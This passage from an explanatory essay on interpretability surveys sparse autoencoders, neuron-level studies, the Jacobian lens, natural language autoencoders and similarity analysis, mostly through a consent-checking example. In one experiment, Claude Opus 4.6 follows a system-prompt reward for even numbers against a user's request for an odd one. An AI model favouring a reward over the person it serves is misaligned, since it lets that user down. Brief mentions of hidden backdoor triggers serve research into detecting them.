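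Researchers call this *feature absorption*, because a specific entry has absorbed part of a more general one. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an entry for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate entry for "short" activates instead. To detect absorption, a researcher can train a linear probe for the same concept. An input is suspect if the probe responds strongly to it but the concept's dictionary entry doesn't, and another active entry points in a similar direction to the probe.

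Entries can also *split* when researchers train a larger dictionary. An entry for the word "bank" may split usefully into entries for investment banks and river banks, or into entries that only detect the word. A small dictionary might have one entry for harm where a larger one has separate entries for poisoning, theft and threats. How many concepts of harm the model seems to have therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

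The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed, which sets its starting weights, among other things. When researchers train again on the same data with a different seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Frequent and semantically clear features tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more. If a feature for consent appears in one dictionary but not in the next, its absence is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, and its presence may be partly due to chance.

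Part of the trouble is that the data may not determine a single answer. Barez and colleagues write the ideal case as

*h* = *D*\**z*\* + *ε*

where *D*\* is the true dictionary, *z*\* says how much of each entry is present, and *ε* is noise. Training can recover *D*\* if its entries are close enough to perpendicular, but when they overlap a lot, several sparse combinations may produce the same activation. "Harm plus weapon words" and "armed attack" are two such combinations for (2, 3). Barez and colleagues think that heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. It's also possible that there is no true dictionary to recover.

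Other faults mostly waste space in the dictionary. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 percent of the features may be *dead*, meaning they almost never activate, and others may be near-duplicates of one another.

Dictionaries can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Thomas Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got features that seemed interpretable. As with probes on random networks, the structure can come from the text itself, and an SAE can find entries for particular words or topics even if the network does nothing useful with them. So a readable label isn't evidence that training gave the model a concept.

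Dictionaries also leave things out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstructions usually made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed in reply, but noted that it is hard to convert a change in loss into computing power. SAEs have improved since then, but a dictionary that accounts for most of an activation may still miss much of what the model has learned, because the last small improvements in a language model's predictions take most of the training.

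In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A probe that used a single dictionary entry couldn't even fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 entries could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but on unfamiliar kinds it did clearly worse than an ordinary linear probe on the activations. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. If the entries were the model's real concepts, the probe should have done better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, because using only a few of them should make it less likely to rely on irrelevant clues. The team found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in datasets, but decided to give fundamental research on them a lower priority.

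The linear probe did well, so the model contained the information about harm, but the dictionary hadn't captured it in just a few entries. These results therefore don't show that the model lacked a concept of harm.

### Back to the neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because they thought neurons were unreadable. In 2026 several groups questioned this. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and traced behaviours to circuits of about 100 neurons. This view reached a much larger audience in October, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and had helped establish the earlier view.

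To follow the claims, it helps to know what a neuron in a current language model computes. In many models it is

activation = SiLU(*w*gate · *h*) × (*w*in · *h*)

where *w*gate and *w*in are learned vectors. SiLU works like a gate. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. When the gate is open, the other factor can have either sign, so a neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two *poles* and counts them separately. The neuron then adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed output vector, to the residual stream.

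From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Estimates of interpretability from 2023 were far lower. In one small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

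Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its uses were unrelated. In other cases the error came from the researchers' tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated uses because the tool analyzed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

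The essay's evidence from image models is more systematic. When Cammarata and colleagues first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After some changes to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger networks had a neuron for each kind. If superposition were the reason neurons are hard to interpret, the smallest networks should have combined unrelated things in one neuron.

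This bears directly on the theory, because superposition and ordinary generalisation make different predictions about small networks. The evidence from language models is weaker. Cammarata says that the percentages depend on the threshold chosen for weak activations and on what counts as one job. One can often think of something that two uses of a neuron have in common. For example, Cammarata says that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both. That could well be right, but such explanations need to be tested in a way that could prove them wrong.

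*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found that neurons were a poor choice for explaining AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave more complete and more understandable explanations. Cammarata's view that architecture matters might explain this, since AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, but the result still means that not all neural networks have readable neurons.

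### Predicting what a neuron will do

In November Goodfire published more demanding tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. In such a model, many of the MLPs are separate "experts", and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, in roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of its range. So a description of a neuron can leave out most of its weaker activations and still cover most of what it does.

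Tigges and colleagues then studied how each neuron interacts with others by tracing which earlier neurons drove a strong activation and which later ones used it. They grouped similar cases into *modes*. A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated texts may have only one mode, because the texts may activate it for the same reason and with the same effect. Most neurons had a single mode or one overwhelmingly more important than the rest. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

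Finally, AI agents studied neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** given the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- **Simulation:** a model used the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers ablated the real neuron and inserted the guesses. Where activations were strong, this undid 73 percent of the damage that it was possible to undo.
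- **Synthesis:** a model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most informative of these tests because it checks the description against what the neuron does in the model. Detection is much easier to pass. If a neuron responded only to the word "Denver", the description "Colorado" would still distinguish the texts that activate it from random ones most of the time.

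Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions, which was necessary because random directions can seem interpretable too. An early article on visualising features, which a forum user quotes in *How to understand "individual neurons are the basis directions of activation space"?*, reported that they often do, though less often than neurons. If neurons and random directions were equally easy to describe, the descriptions would reflect regularities in the text, much as an SAE's features can on a random network. The comparison supports the claim that neurons are the units in which the model computes only if neurons are easier to describe than random directions.

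### What a neuron adds

Later that month, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, who did the work at Anthropic, approached the question by looking mainly at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, and less at what activates it. They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say.

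One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks polysemantic, because the two topics are unrelated. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap answer three older objections to studying neurons. The most familiar is that a single neuron can have several unrelated jobs, but they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Researchers had also thought that models represent concepts differently from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers couldn't be compared. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The last objection was that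 facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they are, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read how the model recalled it.

The 1 percent figure covers only unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at the same time. A neuron could still add one concept when it is positive in one context and an unrelated concept when it is negative in another. Knowing what the neuron adds in one context is enough to explain a single answer, but someone who wants to monitor a model through one neuron would need to know everything that neuron does.

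### How many neurons is that?

Tigges and colleagues' figures on sparsity come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether they hold in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of *dense* models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

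| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The study also repeated the neuron count for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire tested. Besides the experts that the router chooses, this model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, not 7.8 percent. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss.

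Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because of the router. If the router sends an expert only tokens of a certain kind, that expert's neurons will look selective whatever they do. In two other models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

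This is consistent with the claim that single neurons are readable, but it shows how many there would be to read. A full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would cover about 286,000 neurons and their interactions. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found are much smaller, at about 100 neurons, because each explains one behaviour rather than everything that goes into predicting ordinary text. A check for harm might need only a circuit of that kind, provided that somebody has picked the right behaviour and prompts.

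Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), concerns the choice of prompts. Mechanistic interpretability was originally meant, in part, to explain and anticipate problems that nobody has seen yet, including in situations unlike the training data. Results on ordinary text may not carry over to those situations. An average over ordinary text can also hide damage to a rare concept. Suppose a judgement about consent matters for one token in 10,000, and ablation raises the loss on that token from 2 to 12. The average loss then rises by only 0.001, which is 0.05 percent if the average was 2 before ablation. The model could therefore lose the concept entirely and remain well within the 2.9 percent.

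Outside Goodfire, opinion on the October essay was divided. MIT Technology Review gathered reactions on 19 October, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised them. One researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

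Potts's complaint has had less force since November, when Tigges and colleagues ran tests that descriptions could have failed. Hilton's is harder to answer with more descriptions, because a list of what every neuron responds to helps a great deal in understanding a model but doesn't describe what the model computes.

### From a description to a concept

An accurate description may not describe the concept that someone hoped to find. People can understand how the neuron came to respond to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", but nobody had a concept that covered just those three things. By Freiesleben's definition, that grouping could become a human concept once researchers start to use it and talk about it. But that wouldn't tell a developer whether the model has the concept of consent that the clinic's patients have. Barez and colleagues define concepts broadly enough to include reusable units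 of information in a network that people have no words for.

Labels can make the gap hard to see. Suppose the clinic's model has a neuron that is active exactly when a patient writes "yes", and an agent labels it "the patient consents". If, as before, 95 percent of patients who consent write the word and 5 percent of the others do, the label would correctly predict whether the neuron is active for 95 percent of patients. It would do at least as well on random text. To find the mistake, the judge model would need threads in which a patient wrote "yes" under threat, or agreed without using the word. Goodfire's tests can include such cases, but somebody has to think of them, as with probes.

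A complete description of a neuron also has to cover both what activates it and what it adds to the output. The Llama neuron responds to mentions of password crackers and Gospels and adds the name John, but knowing what it responds to gives almost no idea of what it adds. A neuron that was active whenever a request was dangerous might add words of warning or refusal, or the name of a poison, and only some of these would amount to using a concept of harm.

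A model's size may also affect whether its parts match human concepts. If language models follow the pattern Cammarata found in image models, a small model might have one neuron for everything people frown on, including violence, swearing and tax evasion, while a larger model might separate them. The small model's neuron would be easy to describe and often active on harmful requests, but it would represent the wrong concept for deciding what to refuse.

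*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* offers some evidence of how closely single neurons match the concept of harm. Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text, as part of a test of whether neurons could help in safety audits. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar texts, so they respond to more than alarming words. They usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Those classifiers can combine information from many places, which suggests that no single neuron contains all the model's information about harm.

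For the same reason, failing to find a neuron for consent would prove little. The model might have separate neurons for agreement, pressure, deception and withdrawal, and combine them correctly in later layers. Some concepts also have a shape that no single neuron could capture. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes models that represent months as a loop, years as a smooth curve, and colours as surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. A neuron for the 1920s might cover one stretch of the curve for years without representing the concept of a year.

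Searching a model's own parts is most useful for finding explanations that nobody had considered. A researcher who probes for harm has to think of illegality before testing for it, but one who reads through the neurons behind a refusal may come across a neuron for crime. The researcher can then add the missing control by writing some requests that are harmful but legal and others that are illegal but harmless, and seeing which ones the model refuses when that neuron is ablated.

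## Can activations be translated into words?

Neurons and dictionary entries need labels, and somebody has to write them. But a language model already contains a part that turns activations into words. At the last layer it multiplies the residual stream by a fixed table of numbers, the *unembedding matrix* *W*, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The *logit lens*, which a writer called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies this last step to an earlier layer:

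logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*h*))

Here norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of the words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The method works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing at an early layer as at the last one. This is roughly true near the end of the model and much less so in earlier layers.

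### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the assumption with a measurement. Suppose a researcher changes an activation at token position *t* by a tiny amount *δ*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. At any such position *t*′,

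change in *h*(final, *t*′) ≈ [∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)] × *δ*

The part in square brackets is a matrix called the *Jacobian*. Each of its entries gives the change in one number of the final stream per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses an average of these matrices:

*J* = average over *t*, *t*′ ≥ *t* and prompts of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

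J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

The team computed a separate *J* for each layer, using 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text. If *J* left every activation unchanged, this method would be the logit lens.

The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes two things, the model's general disposition to say a word and whatever it is using the concept for at that moment. Suppose a researcher nudges activations along one direction in three contexts and records how the scores of three words change:

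| Context | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about how many legs it has | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Question about what it makes | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Request to name it | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +1 | +1 |

The direction seems to stand for "eight" in the first context alone. The average ranks "spider" first, and adding more contexts would further reduce the effects specific to any one question.

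The average includes later positions because a model often retrieves information well before using it. Neel Nanda gives the example of the name Michael Jordan, which leads a model to retrieve "basketball" immediately, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

An older method, the *tuned lens*, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on problems with unspoken steps, the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of those steps.

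### A small part of the activation

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the activations you can produce by combining only a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, and subtracting none. Every activation is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in activations.

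This small part has a large effect on the model's answers. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. At the middle layers the J-lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The answer changed to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated step, a swap produced the answer that matched the new word 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

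In Sonnet 4.5, swapping an unspoken concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests the experiment did more than swap the answers. If the "spider" direction worked only because it contained a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The team also found directions for unspoken concepts without the J-lens, by subtracting average activations as in a difference-of-means probe. They split each direction into its J-space part, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the team stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. So most of the direction a probe finds may play little part in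 this kind of reasoning, even when the probe finds the right concept.

Gurnee and colleagues tested what else depends on the J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except directions for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Under the heaviest ablation, its accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on math problems fell much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

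### Reading the list

A word can appear in the J-lens readout without affecting the task. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue a passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The readout had listed "Spanish" in every case.

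The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When it continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line at about the right place, so it must keep some count of characters. Yet numbers appear in the readout only when somebody asks how long the lines are. So even if "consent" never appeared in the readout while the clinic's model processed a thread, the model might still be using the concept in a well-practised routine.

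Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a case in which a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently without realising the danger. "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the readout while the model is still processing the message. In the same model before post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant, these words appear only once it starts to respond. This is evidence that the post-trained model represents the danger before it starts its response.

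The words in such a list may not each name a separate concept. After the model read the single word "shark", its readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), suggest that the typical count of 25 active directions is inflated, because several words can describe facets of one thing. They think the contents may be better understood as a single "state of mind". On that reading, "WARNING" and "dangerous" could belong to one concept that neither word names accurately on its own.

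Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as an approximate and incomplete way to capture a model's verbalisable representations. In about the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and the team doesn't know whether those layers contain no verbalisable representations or the lens can't read them. Even in later layers, some of the word lists make no sense to them. The lists also don't show how their words relate to one another. A list containing "doctor", "patient" and "threat" wouldn't show who made the threat, which is the main thing to know about consent in that case.

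### Results on open models

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, and Nanda reported a partial replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short prompts. Tests on misspelled words and translation worked. Swapping a concept had a weak effect, in the expected direction, on the model's reports of what it was thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

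The most awkward result is for questions with an unspoken step. Swapping the unspoken concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answers themselves always worked better. This would be expected if the concept's direction merely contained some of the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. Nanda still finds the evidence from Claude persuasive, but expects the lens to miss concepts and produce many false positives. Nanda would therefore use it mainly to generate hypotheses.

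Another attempt, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, didn't reproduce the method on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers ready-made lenses for eight models, so more tests should follow.

### From words to sentences

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns an activation into a few sentences, which can express who threatened whom. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. The *verbalizer* receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. It's the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the dictionary entries. Training minimises

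loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖²

and the team measures success by

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training has three stages:

1. Both halves start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation comes from.
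2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would need to attend to in order to continue them. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance.
3. The verbalizer describes new activations, and reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that bring the reconstructor close to the original. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. By the end, the pair explains 60 to 80 percent.

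The loss does not reward readable English. In early experiments without the second stage, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as their scores improved.

The descriptions can suggest explanations that researchers might not have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One such prompt mentioned vodka, which looked like the trigger, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The team guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and later found such examples. Anthropic also uses NLAs in safety audits of its models.

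The team tested descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, the system prompt gave a reward for even numbers, and Opus 4.6 then usually gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed activations from the old and new versions, and steered the model with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. The edit didn't mention any number for the model to say, so this is better evidence than a similar test on a poem, where changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time. But the model's preference for even numbers was fragile, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

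### Fluent and wrong

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. One description, generated from a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were right about general themes more often than about details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The reconstructions improved during training, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

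All these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. A concept check depends instead on claims about what the model represents, and researchers usually have no known correct answers to compare those claims with.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but the description may still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, a verbalizer might call every harmful request harmless and every harmless one harmful. If the reconstructor has learned the same reversed code, it can reconstruct the activations perfectly even though every description is false.

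The second stage of training makes such a complete reversal unlikely, because both halves start with the ordinary meanings of words. Editing would also expose it, since changing "harmless" to "harmful" would make the model *less* likely to refuse. A subtler mistake could remain after training and go undetected by editing, such as describing an activation that tracks only the word "yes" as "the patient consents". If a researcher changes "consents" to "refuses", the activation moves from "yes" to "no" and the clinic's model withholds the records, as it would if the description were correct.

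Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information is mostly in the text's meaning, not its exact wording. These tests don't show whether the descriptions are true, since a false description keeps its meaning when it is reworded or translated.

The verbalizer can also add information that isn't in the activation. An activation might encode only that a request mentions bleach and ammonia. The verbalizer could have learned in training that mixing them produces a toxic gas, and write "request involving a toxic gas". A reader would then credit the model under study with a concept of harm when it had only detected two words. In an NLA the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so that model probably contains the same information somewhere,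 but it may not have been using it when it produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle make inferences beyond what an activation encodes.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined this problem in earlier verbalizers. The researchers taught one model new facts that the verbalizer had not learned, then asked the verbalizer questions that required those facts. They found that verbalizers may fail to answer such questions unless the input text alone gives the answer. Reconstructing the input text from the activation and then answering from that text was also competitive on some standard tests. Passing those tests may therefore show only that the activation preserves the input.

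### Tests with known answers

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used questions with known answers. They trained NLAs on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and asked the model to identify an essay writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age group. For nearly all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions therefore revealed true information that the model didn't report when asked directly, though the verbalizer may have inferred some of it.

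A second test measured whether NLA descriptions could show why the model had made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen answered the last question wrongly, the researchers removed the square and ran it again to see whether the answer changed. A judge model then had to tell from the NLA description alone whether the square had misled Qwen. Scores stopped improving early in training, and changes to the method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a description can't replace an intervention for finding out whether a concept caused a decision.

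With longer training, some descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem, even while reconstruction kept improving. This is a measured example of the gap that Šekrst and Geld warn about. A short final stage, in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

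*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges descriptions one claim at a time and counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it. This is a sensible standard for what an activation contains, but by design it doesn't cover what the model later does with those contents.

### When there is no word

The J-lens scores every token in the vocabulary, so it always produces a list, even when no token names what the activation represents. For the armed attack in the weapons example, the list might put "weapon" first and "harm" second. Like a dictionary, this list would not show whether the model has combined two concepts or has a single one. Gurnee and colleagues found a real case with "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. It appears in the readout as two separate words that the reader has to put together.

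One remedy is to give whole phrases their own directions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and ranks the phrase against other vocabulary by comparing their directions with the activation. To check that the ranking depends on the activation, the researchers swap in a different activation while keeping the candidates fixed. The method still needs candidate phrases, which it generates from the source text and a clue about the first token.

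The concepts the J-lens can display depend partly on how a model's developers divided text into tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" kept appearing after ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun. When told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, Qwen normally explained the joke, but under steering it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The result is preliminary. Nanda suspects that models trained mainly on English have something similar, but that the lens can't show it because no single English token expresses it.

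An NLA has more room and could write "agreed because the doctor threatened to stop treatment", or spend several sentences on Kim's example of *jeong*. But some information may be impossible to put into words. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other techniques can detect it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would find it. A verbalizer that learned its style from ordinary summaries may also describe an unfamiliar grouping with the nearest familiar words. For example, if the model's category were agreement plus politeness, the verbalizer might call it "consent".

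## Does the model's concept match the human one?

Even if someone finds a direction in the clinic's model that responds to consent in any wording and controls which records the model releases, the model's concept of consent could have different boundaries from the patients'. It might include a young child's agreement, for instance, or leave out a nod. Researchers can't compare a person's concept with a model's directly, so they compare how people and models relate many things to one another.

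### Measuring a match

Comparing activations directly doesn't work, even between two networks. As Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out, training the same system twice on the same data gives two different vectors for "cat", because training starts from random numbers. But in both networks "cat" will be close to "kitten" and far from "truck". *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares these relationships and ignores the directions themselves:

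1. Ask people how similar the two things in each pair are.
2. Get similarities for the same pairs from the model, either by comparing its activations or by asking it for ratings.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists.

Here is a very small example:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| dog–car | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| cat–car | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If *p* is people's rating of a pair, *m* is the model's, and a bar marks an average, the correlation is

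*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √(Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²)

The top of this fraction is 0.293 and the bottom is 0.297, so *r* is about 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yet in the model, cats are closer to cars than dogs are, while people see no such difference. The correlation depends mostly on the big gap between the dog–cat pair and the other two pairs, so a small disagreement about cars hardly affects it.

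An important disagreement can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the clinic tests its model on 50 message threads: 25 clear agreements, 24 clear refusals and one "yes" written under threat. People group the threatened patient with the refusals, while the model groups them with the agreements. If two threads have a similarity of 1 when they are in the same group and 0 otherwise, the model is wrong about all 49 pairs that include the threatened patient. But it is right about the other 1,176 pairs, so the correlation between its similarities and people's is still 0.92.

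RSA also doesn't measure where a concept's boundary lies. Two people could give identical similarity ratings, both placing an insult between a joke and a punch, even if only one of them would call the insult harm.

A model's score means little without a *ceiling*, the score people get when researchers compare them with one another. A model that scores 0.79 is close to human if people agree at 0.84, but well short if they agree at 0.97. Averages over large groups agree more closely than individuals do, so a ceiling from one study can't serve as the standard for another.

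### Inside the model

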